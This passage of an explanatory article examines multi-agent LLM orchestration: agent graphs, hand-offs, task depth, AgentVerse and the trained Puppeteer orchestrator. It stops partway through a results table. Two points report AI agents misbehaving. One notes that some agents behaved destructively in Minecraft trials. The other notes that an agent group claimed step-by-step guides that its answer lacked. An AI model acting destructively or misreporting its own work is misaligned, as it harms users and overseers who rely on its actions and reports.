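# Orchestrating LLM agents as a directed graph: how the next agent is chosen, whether it pays, and why long tasks are hard

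## Agents, hand-offs and the graph they form

A multi-agent system is software that divides a task among several agents. Each agent runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on a great deal of text to continue a passage and follow written instructions. In many of these systems, an orchestrator, which may be a program or another model, decides which agent acts next and when to stop. Agents pass their results to one another, so the record of a finished task forms a directed graph, a set of points with arrows between them. Developers have used these systems for software, web research and financial analysis. Researchers disagree about whether a team of agents does this work better than a single agent.

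### Agents and activations

*Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (Dang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a triple, $a = (m, r, t)$. Here $m$ is the language model, $r$ is the reasoning pattern or prompt (such as a standing instruction to criticise a draft), and $t$ is the set of tools the agent may use, such as web search or a Python interpreter. Changing any part makes a new agent, so a dozen agents can share one model. Some definitions add more parts; *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists memory and planning separately. The three-part definition is enough for asking which agent should act next, because the orchestrator interacts with an agent only by passing it text and receiving one contribution back. One such call is an activation.

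Between activations the system keeps a task state, a record of the job so far that includes the request, drafts, tool output and error messages. Dang and colleagues describe the work as a loop over this state. At step $t$ the orchestrator reads the state $S_t$ and the task description $\tau$ and draws an agent from a probability distribution, $a_t \sim \pi(S_t, \tau)$. That agent reads its share of the state and produces an output $o_t$, which the system adds to the record, $S_{t+1} = \Phi(S_t, o_t)$. The loop repeats until the orchestrator picks an agent whose only job is to stop or the budget runs out. The activation policy $\pi$ can be a line of code that always calls the tester after the coder, a language model that reads the state and names an agent, or a policy that improves through trial and reward, like the orchestrator that Dang and colleagues trained.

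### What a hand-off carries

A hand-off passes work from one agent to another, usually in a written message that leaves something out, often on purpose. MacNet, the system in *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024), passes on only the finished product of each exchange and drops the conversation that produced it. As a result, in a network where every agent connects to every other, the text that the last agent must read grows in proportion to the number of agents rather than to its square.

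The receiving agent misses whatever the message leaves out. If two agents each write half of a program, neither may mention that one half defines a function called "days_between" while the other half calls "date_diff". *SquidAgent* (2026) attributes part of the cost of parallel work to such implicit dependencies, which include shared names, formats and design decisions that a single agent would settle while working.

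Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much is lost in hand-offs, using 56 small text games with hidden rules. Either a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history, or eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain, losing between 19% and 48% of what they gained from keeping their history. Most of the loss came from summarising a summary rather than from the length limit. In the games where the loss was largest, letting each writer reread the full record of earlier rounds recovered 70% to 82% of it, with notes of the same length. Liu built these toy games so that the rules would fit in a note. This makes the measurement clean, but the results are weak evidence of how large the loss is in ordinary work.

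OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* uses "handoff" more narrowly, for a one-way transfer of control in which a specialist takes over the conversation. OpenAI does not use the word when a manager calls the specialist as a tool and stays in charge, although work also passes between agents in that case.

### One small program, four graphs

The agent graph is a pair $G = (V, E)$, where $V$ is the set of agents and an edge $(u, v)$ in $E$ means that agent $v$ received output from agent $u$. The shape of this graph is called its topology.

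Suppose a user wants a short program that reads two dates and prints the number of days between them. A planner (P) breaks the job into steps, a coder (C) writes the program, and a tester (T) runs it on sample dates and reports wrong answers. These roles can be arranged in several ways, and what happens after a failed test is different in each.

| Topology | Edges | What becomes of a failed test |
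|---|---|---|
| Chain | (P,C), (C,T) | It ends the run; the coder has already finished |
| Star, planner at the centre | (P,C), (C,P), (P,T), (T,P) | It goes to the planner, which may call the coder again |
| Tree, with two coders and two testers | (P,C₁), (P,C₂), (C₁,T₁), (C₂,T₂) | It stays in its own branch while the other branch carries on |
| Cycle | (P,C), (C,T), (T,C) | It goes straight back to the coder |

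Real systems use all of these. *G-Designer* (2024) lists ChatDev and MetaGPT as chains, AutoGen as a star and SoA as a tree. *AgentCoder* (2023) uses a cycle, in which one agent runs the tests and returns the error messages to the programmer agent until the code passes. In *AgentForge* (2026), a separate debugger makes the repairs. It receives the code with the full error output and gets three attempts by default.

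Papers don't use names like "chain" and "star" consistently. *Topology Matters* (2025) draws its chains and stars with arrows in both directions, so even a chain contains small loops. MacNet allows only one-way arrows and no cycles. Two papers that both report on "a chain" may therefore have tested different graphs, so it is safer to compare their lists of edges.

### Where the graph comes from

A diagram that a developer draws before a run can look the same as one that a researcher reconstructs from the log afterwards. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the reusable template, the graph that a particular run used, and the trace of what happened in that run. It then sorts systems by when their structure is decided.

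With a fixed graph, the developer decides in advance that the planner feeds the coder, the coder feeds the tester, and a failed test goes back at most three times. A request for a chess program follows the same arrows as a request for a date calculator. A fixed graph can still contain loops and conditions. Yue and colleagues count a pre-written rule such as "if retrieval fails, retry once" as static because the branch existed before the run began. By the same reasoning, the repair loops in AgentCoder and AgentForge are static.

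Other systems build a new graph for each task. A generator reads the request and might connect only a coder and a tester for the date program, but a planner and four coders for the chess program. The agents then work through that graph, which does not change during the run. Yue and colleagues put G-Designer in this class.

In the remaining case, there is no diagram beforehand. The orchestrator picks an agent from a pool, reads the new state and picks another. If the date program passes its tests at the first attempt, the graph has no arrow from the tester to the coder. The orchestrator of Dang and colleagues works this way, while AgentVerse, a system from 2023, recruits its group again in each round. A cycle in a log may come from a loop that a developer wrote into the program, so it does not show that the orchestrator found a feedback loop useful.

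How do single picks add up to a graph? Say the first version of the date program miscounts leap years. The tester reports the error, the coder repairs it, and the second test passes. The run has five activations, which in order of time make a line:

$$P_1 \to C_2 \to T_3 \to C_4 \to T_5$$

A line like this has no cycle, since no activation can feed an earlier one. Dang and colleagues recover the graph by folding the sequence, which merges all activations of an agent into one node. Here $C_2$ and $C_4$ become C, and $T_3$ and $T_5$ become T. The four arrows become three, (P,C), (C,T) and (T,C), because the step from coder to tester occurred twice. The path from the coder to the tester and back is now a cycle.

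A cycle also forms whenever an agent acts again on material derived from its own earlier output, because the arrows in between start and end at that agent's node. If the planner sends the coder two functions, one after the other, and the second job uses nothing from the first, the coder acts twice but the graph has no cycle. MacNet separates control flow (the order of turns) from data flow (whose output goes to whom). Folding also discards information, since the three arrows above look the same whether the tester sent the program back once or nine times.

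### One agent as the comparison

The single-agent baseline is one agent that has the same tools as the team and does the whole task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, define it as a single loop controlled by one model instance, and they include agents that review their own work. A planner, a coder and a tester make at least three model calls, so comparing them with a single call can't show whether the team gained from dividing the work or just from making more calls. Kim and colleagues therefore gave the single agent proportionally more rounds to match the team's budget.

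A second reason is that one agent can often imitate the team. When all the members of a team run on the same model, that model can instead receive the planner's, coder's and tester's instructions in turn within one conversation. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove that the two procedures produce the same distribution of transcripts if the tools are deterministic, the choice of the next role depends only on the visible history, and the model's sampling is deterministic or uses shared randomness. The proof is by induction over steps and relies on both procedures giving the model the same prompt and history at each step. In experiments on seven benchmarks, the single agent matched such teams and cost less, because the model could reuse its stored computation for text it had already processed.

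The theorem assumes that every role reads the full history, and it does not cover teams that mix different models. When hand-offs leave information out, the single agent sees more than any member of the team, which may help it or may make the relevant line harder to find. If a team runs on one model, any advantage has to come from a specific source, such as shorter contexts or parallel work. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* likewise advises developers to start with one agent whenever they can.

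### Long tasks and dependent tasks

Sequential dependence is the degree to which a task's steps need the results of earlier steps and so cannot run in parallel. The horizon of a task is the number of dependent steps it requires. Converting three hundred files from one format to another is a long task, but no file depends on any other, so one script or three hundred agents could do it at once. Repairing an old server has more sequential dependence, because the first command may fail with an unfamiliar error, and fixing that error may expose a second one that extra agents could not have found earlier. Some researchers measure horizon in the hours a skilled person would need, but that is a different quantity, because a person can spend a day on independent chores.

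Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, measured this distinction in command-line tasks. They define a task's work as its number of operations, and its depth as the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read one output before it can choose the next commands. They estimated depth by telling two models how many turns they had, with caps from 1 to 80, and recording the smallest cap under which either model still passed. Of the 296 machine-generated tasks that counted as solved, 278 (94%) passed within three turns. Tasks that people had written or reviewed were hardly deeper, with 11 of 105 needing a cap of five or more.

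Many benchmarks that look long are therefore mostly wide. Turn counts don't show this because a model with no turn limit takes more turns than it needs. Of 170 tasks that took a model six to ten turns without a limit, 96 could be passed in one. Among the human-made tasks, deeper ones also had lower pass rates for other models, even after Huang and colleagues controlled for work (a rank correlation of −0.31). The raw turn count had no relation to pass rates once they controlled for depth.

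Their estimate depends on the two models and on the software that ran them. Depth is narrower than sequential dependence, because it counts only the dependencies that force the agent to stop and look at a result. Ten commands that each process the previous one's result cannot run in parallel, but a single script can contain all ten, so their depth is one.

### Two questions and the evidence on them

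The first question is whether a team of agents completes more tasks than one agent on the same compute, or the same tasks on less. The second is why teams falter on tasks with many dependent steps. The evidence is of several kinds. Designers test their own systems, usually against baselines they chose themselves. Observers record how agents behave without a script. Controlled studies compare teams with one agent at a matched budget, and other researchers read the logs of failed runs to find what went wrong. There are also experiments that lengthen a task step by step, mathematical arguments about lost information and compounding errors, and a few long projects that agent teams have finished. These sources disagree, and even the theorems conflict. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, attribute much of the conflict to differing assumptions. The proofs that favour one agent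 assume that its accuracy does not fall as its context fills up, while a prominent proof in favour of teams lets them make several calls at every step without counting the extra compute.

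## AgentVerse: a group recruited again each round

AgentVerse is an early system in which the team can change during a task. Researchers from Tsinghua University, Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and Tencent built it and ran it on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *AgentVerse* (2023), Chen, Su and colleagues criticised earlier systems because their agents kept the same roles throughout, which made it hard for a team to adapt. In AgentVerse, a model called the recruiter writes a short description of each expert the task seems to need, and it can write different ones after a failed attempt.

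### One round, stage by stage

A round starts with the recruiter, $M_r$. Its prompt contains the user's goal $g$ and the number of experts needed, and it writes a one-line description of each expert, such as a civil engineer who has built energy storage facilities. Each description goes into the prompt of a separate agent, and these agents form the group $\mathcal{M} = M_r(g)$. The recruiter varies only the prompt, so the experts share one model and one set of tools.

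The experts then decide what to do in one of two ways. In the horizontal structure, every expert $m_i$ proposes a decision $a_{m_i}$, and a function $f$, such as a summary, merges these into a group decision $A = f(\{a_{m_i}\}_i)$. When the task involves tools, the experts speak in a fixed order until they agree on who does what, and an extra agent reads the conversation and writes one subtask for each of them.

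The vertical structure has one solver and one or more reviewers. The solver drafts an answer $a^*_0$ and revises it when the reviewers object, until they agree or the number of revisions $k$ reaches a limit. The last draft $a^*_k$ becomes the decision $A$.

Next the agents carry out the decision, which changes the state of the environment, $s_{\text{new}} = \mathcal{T}(s_{\text{old}}, A)$. In a tool task, each expert works on its own subtask with a search engine, a browser or a Python interpreter. For coding problems with GPT-4, another agent writes unit tests (short programs that check the code's output), and the system runs them. When the task is to write a paragraph containing certain words, a program lists the missing ones. For school maths problems, the agents have nothing to execute.

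An evaluator, also a language model in these experiments, then compares the new state with the goal and writes feedback, $r = \mathcal{R}(s_{\text{new}}, g)$. If the goal is unmet, the feedback goes to the recruiter and a new round begins. Chen and colleagues describe the loop as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. Reinforcement learning uses this model to improve a policy from numerical rewards. AgentVerse uses the same notation but does no learning, because $\mathcal{R}$ returns written feedback and no model's weights change.

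One run printed in the paper began with a request for suggestions on building a hydrogen storage station in Ohio. The recruiter chose a chemical engineer, a civil engineer and an environmental scientist, who produced a plan after three passes of discussion. The evaluator gave the plan 8 for comprehensiveness and 6 for novelty, asked for more on costs, and suggested recruiting experts in advanced materials. The second group had a chemical engineer who specialised in advanced materials, an economist, and a lawyer who knew Ohio's energy rules. They added a cost-benefit analysis and a section on hazardous storage regulations to the plan.

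The group does not always change this much. When the task was to plan a three-day orientation for new engineers, AgentVerse again recruited a chief executive, a software engineer, a personnel specialist and a project manager in the second round, with slightly different descriptions.

### The two structures as graphs

Chen and colleagues don't list the edges of their agent graphs, so the edges below are reconstructed from their description and printed prompts. X, Y and Z are experts who speak in that order, S is a solver, and V₁ to V₃ are its reviewers.

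| Structure | Edges during the discussion | Shape after folding |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | First pass: (X,Y), (X,Z), (Y,Z). Later passes add (Y,X), (Z,X), (Z,Y) | Every expert connects to every other |
| Vertical | (S,V₁), (V₁,S), (S,V₂), (V₂,S), (S,V₃), (V₃,S) | Star with the solver at the centre |

Either shape sits inside a larger loop. The recruiter has an arrow to every expert, the experts' result goes to the evaluator, and the evaluator's advice goes back to the recruiter. Since a new prompt makes a new agent, the Ohio run contains six expert nodes after two rounds, three for each group. Only the recruiter, the evaluator and helpers such as the summariser appear in both rounds, so the loop returns to the recruiter and the evaluator but not to the same experts.

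The arrow from evaluator to recruiter makes the system adaptive, but of the printed recruiter prompts, only the one for tool tasks has a slot for advice. The prompts for dialogue, maths, code and the writing exercise have slots only for the problem and the number of experts. If the experiments used these prompts as printed, the recruiter for a maths problem received the same text in every round and could not learn what had gone wrong. The prompt for the Ohio example is not printed.

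### What the task state decides, and what the designers fixed

| Choice | Who makes it | Depends on the task state? |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' descriptions | Recruiter, every round | Yes, when it reads the evaluator's advice |
| Whether to start another round | Evaluator, up to a limit | Yes |
| When a discussion ends | The experts, by agreeing, up to a limit | Yes |
| The number of experts | Designers, for each task | No |
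| Horizontal or vertical discussion | Designers, for each task | No |
| Speaking order in open discussion | Designers | No |
| The order of the four stages | Designers | No |

Chen and colleagues used four experts for dialogue, code and the writing exercise, two for maths, and two or three for tool tasks. They used the vertical structure for every benchmark that needs one answer and the horizontal structure for tool tasks. The public release of the code, OpenBMB's *AgentVerse* (2023), has separate configuration files for particular tasks and models, such as one for the coding benchmark with GPT-3.5. Where the evaluator gives graded scores, the released code accepts a result once every score reaches 8, a threshold that is described as arbitrary in a comment beside that line.

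Most of the activation policy is therefore ordinary code. The reviewers follow the solver, and execution follows the discussion, whatever the draft looks like. The task state affects which agents fill the expert roles and how often the sequence repeats, but no component examines a half-finished solution to choose the agent that would be most useful next.

### What the benchmarks compared

Chen and colleagues tested three set-ups. The simplest was chain of thought, in which a single agent reasons step by step and answers. "Group" was the full system. "Solo" kept the recruiter, execution stage and evaluator but had only one agent in the decision-making stage, so there was no discussion.

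The tasks were short. In the dialogue test, the system wrote the next reply, and GPT-4 judged whether it beat a reply written by a person. The writing exercise measured how many of 20 given concepts a paragraph covered. The maths problems were grade-school questions from the English part of MGSM. In HumanEval, the system writes the body of a Python function, which is then tested, and Chen and colleagues counted only the first answer. They left GPT-3.5 out of the logic puzzles because it did poorly on them in early trials. All figures are percentages.

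| Task | GPT-3.5: chain of thought | GPT-3.5: Solo | GPT-3.5: Group | GPT-4: chain of thought | GPT-4: Solo | GPT-4: Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 81.6 | 81.1 | 85.1 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 96.8 |
| Writing with given concepts | 76.6 | 93.6 | 92.3 | 95.9 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Grade-school maths | 80.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 95.2 | 96.0 | 95.2 |
| Logic puzzles | – | – | – | 59.5 | 64.0 | 66.5 |
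| HumanEval (code) | 73.8 | 74.4 | 75.6 | 83.5 | 87.2 | 89.0 |

Both models are now several generations old, so the differences between set-ups matter more than the scores. Chen and colleagues concluded that Solo and Group consistently beat the lone agent, but the table has two exceptions. Solo with GPT-3.5 scored slightly lower on dialogue, and Group with GPT-4 only tied on maths.

Group adds both a loop with feedback and a discussion among several agents to chain of thought, and a gain over chain of thought could come from either. Solo has the loop but no discussion, so comparing Group with Solo measures what the discussion adds.

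With GPT-4, the loop added more than the discussion on every task except dialogue. On HumanEval, the loop raised the score by 3.7 points and the discussion raised it by another 1.8. The benchmark has 164 problems, so these gains amount to six and three problems. On maths, the discussion lowered the score by 0.8 points, or two problems out of 250. The largest gain from discussion with GPT-4 was 2.5 points, on the logic puzzles.

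The loop also had help that the lone agent lacked. In the writing exercise, the evaluator received a list of missing concepts from a program that measured the same thing as the benchmark's score. With that help, GPT-3.5 rose from 76.6 to 93.6, and adding more agents then lowered the score. On HumanEval, GPT-4 gained 3.7 points from the loop with an agent that wrote unit tests, while GPT-3.5 gained 0.6 without one. The two models differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that outside checks explain the gains. The logic puzzle results are evidence against this, because GPT-4 gained 4.5 points from the loop there although Chen and colleagues describe no outside check on the answers.

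Solo is still not a single-agent baseline as the previous section defines it. A Solo run on HumanEval with GPT-4 involves a recruiter, a solver, a test writer and an evaluator, each with its own prompt. Chen and colleagues did not test one agent that drafts, runs tests and revises within a single conversation. They also did not compare a group that changes between rounds with one that stays the same, or report how many problems went to a second round. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the effect of re-recruitment, the feature that sets AgentVerse apart.

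Chen and colleagues attributed the small gap between Solo and Group to the benchmarks' narrow measures, and gave two examples of what a score might miss. In the Ohio case, the group's advice was more specific, such as checking that the soil could support the tanks. In the desktop calculator task, the group's version had coloured buttons, keyboard input and separate messages for different errors, which the Solo version lacked. These are real improvements, but Chen and colleagues chose the examples themselves, and their own evaluator's second-round scores for the two Ohio plans were within a point of each other on all four scales.

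### When a reviewer talks the solver out of a right answer

With GPT-3.5, the Group did worse than Solo on the writing exercise and on maths. In the maths transcripts, Chen and colleagues repeatedly found that an agent started with the correct answer, then abandoned it after mistaken criticism from another agent. They traced roughly 10% of the errors in maths to this.

That is enough to explain the whole drop. On 250 problems, Solo got 206 right (82.4%) and the Group got 202 (80.8%). A tenth of the Group's 48 errors is about five problems, more than the gap of four.

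The design of the discussion makes such mistakes easy. Each maths reviewer solves the problem again and signals agreement only if its final number matches the solver's, so a reviewer that makes an error objects to a correct answer. The solver must then respond to the objection with a final solution, with no calculator, test or answer key to settle who is right. On code, by contrast, the GPT-3.5 Group beat Solo by 1.2 points. Chen and colleagues guess that bad advice about code affects models less because they see so much code in training, but they did not test this.

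Extra reviewers add extra chances of a false objection. If each reviewer wrongly objects to a correct answer with probability $e$, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of $n$ reviewers does so is

$$1 - (1 - e)^n$$

With $e = 0.05$, an invented figure, the chance is 5% for one reviewer and about 14% for three. Agents that share a model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real increase is probably smaller. Chen and colleagues observed that erroneous critiques on maths problems increased with the number of reviewers, so they limited maths groups to one solver and one reviewer. The Group's maths score in the table already benefits from that choice.

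The conference version of *AgentVerse* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2024) added a test of group size with three runs per setting. Maths accuracy was 83.2% for Solo and 82.3%, 82.8% and 81.6% for groups of two, three and four agents. On programming, Solo scored 73.4% and the same groups scored 74.8%, 74.6% and 74.8%. Averaged over both tasks, three agents did best at 78.7%, against 78.3% for Solo. Chen, Su and colleagues interpret this as an upward trend with diminishing returns, but the standard deviations of those averages were 0.5 points for three agents and 1.0 for Solo, so the 0.4-point difference could easily be chance. The paper does not name the model used for this test, but the scores are close to those of GPT-3.5.

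Agents in GPT-4 groups were not swayed this way. The stronger model evidently held on to correct answers better, but the GPT-4 Group still scored slightly below Solo on maths, and Chen and colleagues do not explain why.

### Ten tasks with tools

The AgentVerse group's widest margin over a single agent in the paper comes from tasks that require tools. No suitable benchmark existed, so Chen and colleagues wrote ten requests that each needed at least two tools, and graded the answers by hand. The requests included a plan for a two-week trip to Japan, with attractions, transport between cities and a weather forecast, and a comparison of Tesla, Ford and Toyota cars. The group completed nine of the ten, while a single ReAct agent, which alternates written reasoning with tool calls, completed three.

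In six of its seven failures, the single agent overlooked part of the request and stopped early. For example, it explained the 24-point game (a puzzle in which players combine four numbers to make 24) and wrote a working solver, but left out the similar games the user had also asked for. The group left them out in its first round too, but the evaluator noticed, and the same two agents supplied them in the second round.

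This suggests that much of the advantage came from the evaluator's check against the original request. A single agent could have had such a check too, so running Solo on these tasks would have tested this explanation, but Chen and colleagues did not do so. More steps alone would probably not have helped the ReAct agent, which usually chose to stop and needed a signal that the job was unfinished.

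The grading was also lenient in places. In its printed answer to a request about home improvement projects, the group writes that it has provided step-by-step guides, but the answer contains none. In the car comparison, the group could not find the price of the Tesla, yet its answer still received a tick for prices. Both count among the nine successes. The group would be well ahead even without them, but ten requests that the system's designers wrote and marked are a small basis for a general claim.

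These tasks were also short. Each expert could make at most ten tool iterations in a round, and on the last one it had to submit a conclusion and mark its subtask as finished or pending. Ten iterations are few for work in which every result determines the next step. A pending subtask could continue in another round, but a newly recruited expert would know about the earlier work only from the text carried over in the prompts.

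### What the group cost

Neither version of the paper reports the tokens, money or time used. The released code adds up what each agent spends, so the totals were available, but the paper compares Solo with Group only on accuracy.

Judging from the list of stages, the first round on a HumanEval problem with GPT-4 and four experts takes roughly eight calls: one for the recruiter, one for the first draft, three for the reviewers, one for a revision, one for the unit tests and one for the evaluator. Solo takes four calls in its first round, and chain of thought takes one. At that rate, the Group made about twice as many calls as Solo to solve three more HumanEval problems.

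Calls also differ in length. In open discussion, every speaker rereads the conversation so far, so three experts who each speak three times write nine messages but read 36 in total. *AgentTaxo*, a 2025 workshop paper on where multi-agent systems use their tokens, identifies this kind of duplication as a major source of extra cost and calls it a "communication tax". Other researchers have since re-run AgentVerse alongside single agents, and their results are a better guide to its efficiency than the original tests.

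### Limits the designers state

Chen and colleagues set the number of experts by hand and would like to automate that choice. They used a model as the evaluator throughout and planned to try people in that role. They note that their benchmarks test one ability at a time and so make little use of a varied group. In trials with the game Minecraft they skipped recruitment, and some agents behaved destructively, which they list as a safety problem for later work.

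Chen and colleagues' most general concern is conversation among several agents. Language models learn to follow instructions from one person at a time, but a member of a group has to judge when to speak and whom to address. They found that this made the decision-making stage difficult, and they suggest research into better ways of managing the conversation. In their own experiments, the agents spoke in a fixed order instead of making that judgement.

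## A trained orchestrator that picks one agent at a time

In AgentVerse a model decides who joins the group, but ordinary code decides who acts after whom. Dang and colleagues built a system called Puppeteer that gives the second decision to a model too, and they trained that model on how its choices turned out. They were motivated partly by efficiency, noting that a fully connected team of 50 agents can need up to ten hours to write a few hundred lines of code. They claim that Puppeteer gets better results than earlier methods and uses less compute, but their experiments support the claim about results much better than the claim about compute.

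### One choice per step

At each step of the loop from the opening section, the policy samples the next agent, $a_t \sim \pi(S_t, \tau)$, and the system adds that agent's output to the state, $S_{t+1} = \Phi(S_t, o_t)$.

Choosing one agent at a time keeps the search small. Ten agents allow 90 possible arrows, and so $2^{90}$ (about $10^{27}$) possible agent graphs, far too many to search. An orchestrator that picks one of ten agents at each of four steps has only 10,000 possible sequences. The sequence can be folded into a graph afterwards, with one node for each agent used. Puppeteer can also follow up to three sequences side by side, so a run may branch even though each branch grows by one agent per step.

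The agents differ in their prompts and tools, and in some experiments also in the model behind them. Some break a task into parts, while others criticise a draft, refine it or summarise the work so far. Some can search the web, read files or run Python code. Training changes only the orchestrator, which is itself a large model. Dang and colleagues started from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 that Nvidia had built to score the quality of other models' answers.

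### What the state has to contain

The orchestrator sees the current state and nothing else. Dang and colleagues write this as a Markov property, which means that the earlier states add nothing once the present one is known:

$$P(a_{t+1} \mid S_0, \dots, S_{t+1}, \tau) = P(a_{t+1} \mid S_{t+1}, \tau)$$

This holds by construction for the choice of agent, because the policy has no other input. Whether such a policy can choose well depends on what $\Phi$ writes into the state.

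In the date program from the opening section, the tester reports that leap years are wrong, the coder tries a repair, and the second test fails with the same message. If $\Phi$ kept only the latest draft and test result, the state would look much the same after both failures. The orchestrator would then call the coder again with about the same probability, and might do so forever. A sensible policy would try a different agent after the repeated failure, but it can do that only if the state records that the repair has already failed once.

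The easy solution is to append every output to the state. The Markov property then does no harm, because the current state includes the full history, but the text the orchestrator must read grows with every step. This hardly matters in a run of four steps. In a run of several hundred, someone has to decide what to drop, and anything dropped can no longer influence which agent acts next.

### Stopping and voting

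The agent that ends a run is called the Terminator. The orchestrator picks the Terminator the same way it picks any other agent, so it learns when to stop through the same training that teaches it which agent to call.

Puppeteer learns which agent to call and, indirectly, when to stop. Its designers fixed how it combines results. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, divides learning to orchestrate into five decisions: when to create an agent, whom to give the work, how to communicate, how to combine results and when to stop. The survey includes Puppeteer, but Zhang found no method in it that explicitly trains when to stop.

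The system combines the outputs from the run by majority vote. If two branches give 365 and one gives 366, the answer is 365. Voting is simple when the answer is a number or a letter, but harder for programs and paragraphs, since two good ones rarely match word for word.

The vote also makes it harder to compare the team with a single model. A single model can answer the same question several times and take the majority answer too, a method called self-consistency. Some of a voting team's gain over a single answer may therefore come from the repeated attempts rather than the orchestrator's choices.

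### Learning from finished runs

The orchestrator learns by REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method. The system runs a task to the end and computes the return, a number that measures how well the run went. It then adjusts the orchestrator's weights to make every choice in that run a little more likely if the return was positive and a little less likely if it was negative, in proportion to the size of the return. Over many runs, the orchestrator comes to favor choices that tend to precede good results.

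In symbols, a run of $T$ steps with return $R$ changes the weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha R\,(g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_T), \qquad g_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid S_t)$$

Here $g_t$ is the direction that makes the choice at step $t$ more likely. The return and the learning rate $\alpha$ set the size of the change, and the system averages the changes over several runs.

Every choice in a run receives the same return. Suppose the orchestrator calls the planner, then a web-search agent that finds nothing useful, then the coder, and the program works. The useless search gets as much credit as the coder. This error averages out only over enough runs, some with the search and some without. Dang and colleagues trained on 200 tasks and suggest that this may have been too few for the problems where they saw little improvement. Zhang's survey classifies Puppeteer as direct evidence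 on reward design but only indirect evidence on how to assign credit.

### What a correct answer is worth

The return combines success with cost. At the end of a run, the system assigns a result $r$, which is 1 or 0 where an answer is right or wrong and a score between 0 and 1 for open-ended work. It then works backwards through the steps:

$$R_T = r - \lambda C_T, \qquad R_t = \gamma R_{t+1} - \lambda C_t \quad (t < T)$$

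$$C_t = F \cdot \log\left(1 + \frac{t}{\varphi}\right)$$

$C_t$ is the cost of step $t$, $F$ measures the compute the step used, in tokens or arithmetic operations, and $\varphi$ is the maximum number of steps. $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes a later success worth slightly less. Dang and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$.

Take $\varphi = 4$, natural logarithms and, for simplicity, $F = 1$ at every step. The four possible steps then cost 0.223, 0.405, 0.560 and 0.693. For a correct run of two steps,

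$$R_2 = 1 - 0.1 \times 0.405 = 0.959, \qquad R_1 = 0.99 \times 0.959 - 0.1 \times 0.223 = 0.928$$

For a correct run of four steps, the same procedure gives 0.931, 0.865, 0.816 and finally 0.786 at the first step. The table compares runs of different lengths, and its last column gives the success rate each length needs to be worth as much, on average, as a two-step run that succeeds 70% of the time.

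| Steps | Return if correct | Return if wrong | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.978 | −0.022 | 65% |
| 2 | 0.928 | −0.062 | 70% |
| 3 | 0.863 | −0.117 | 76% |
| 4 | 0.786 | −0.185 | 84% |

Two extra activations are therefore worthwhile only if they raise the success rate from 70% to about 84%, which means turning almost half of the failed runs into successes. The logarithm also makes the penalty grow with each step, so the same activation is penalized about three times as much at step four as at step one.

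These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that $F = 1$. Because $F$ and $\lambda$ multiply each other, doubling either would mean the four-step run had to succeed 97% of the time. With no cost penalty, it would need to succeed 71% of the time. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that dropping the penalty might improve performance further, but would turn the system back into an ordinary large team.

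In the table, a correct two-step run has a return about fifteen times as large as the loss from a failed one, so under the formula as printed the orchestrator learns mostly from its successes. Many versions of REINFORCE subtract the average return first, so that a below-average run moves the weights in the opposite direction, but the printed formula does not.

### The tests

Dang and colleagues used four datasets. GSM-Hard contains school arithmetic problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions from many subjects. In SRDD, the system writes a program from a description, and the score combines completeness, consistency and whether the program runs. In CommonGen-Hard, it writes coherent text that connects unrelated concepts. All scores run from 0 to 1.

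They divided the models into two pools so that strong models would not hide the contribution of weak ones. The pool of smaller models, Mimas, has six open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The pool of larger models, Titan, has eight, including GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama-3.1-405B. In each pool they tested a mixed team, whose agents run on different models, and a "mono" team, whose agents all run on one Llama model.

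The baselines included single calls to individual models and four published methods. In Self-Refine, a model criticises and revises its own answer. AFlow uses a tree search over programs to find a good workflow in advance. MacNet passes drafts along a fixed graph without cycles, and EvoAgent generates teams by an evolutionary procedure. In the large-pool results below, every row except the last two uses Llama-3.1-405B.

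| Method | GSM-Hard | MMLU-Pro | SRDD | CommonGen-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 0.135 | 0.760 | 0.606 | 0.812 | 0.578 |
| Self-Refine | 0.525 | 0.600 | 0.635 | 0.703 | 0.616 |
| AFlow | 0.540 | 0.750 | 0.648 | 0.822 | 0.690 |
| MacNet | 0.291 | 0.480 | 0.423 | 0.882 | 0.519 |
| EvoAgent | 0.425 | 0.540 | 0.173 | 0.860 | 0.499 |
| Puppeteer, mono, early | 0.540 | 0.691 | 0.626 | 0.811 | 0.667 |
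| Puppeteer, mono, late | 0.610 | 0.760 | 0.770 | 0.842 | 0.745 |
| Puppeteer, mixed, early | 0.660 | 0.740 | 0.619 | 0.738 | 0.689 |
| Puppeteer, mixed, late | 0.700 | 0.830 | 0.764 | 0.799 | 0.773 |

Dang and colleagues split one continuous training run into "early" and "late" phases for convenience, so the early score stands in for the score of an untrained orchestrator. They did not freeze the trained orchestrator and test it on new questions.

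Training raised the mixed team's average from 0.689 to 0.773, with gains on all four datasets. Before training, the mixed team was no better than AFlow, which averaged 0.690 with one large model. The mono team started below AFlow and ended above it. So in the large pool, the advantage over the best published baseline came entirely from training, and letting a model choose the next agent did not help by itself.

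The small pool gives a weaker result.

| Method | GSM-Hard | MMLU-Pro | SRDD | CommonGen-Hard | Average |
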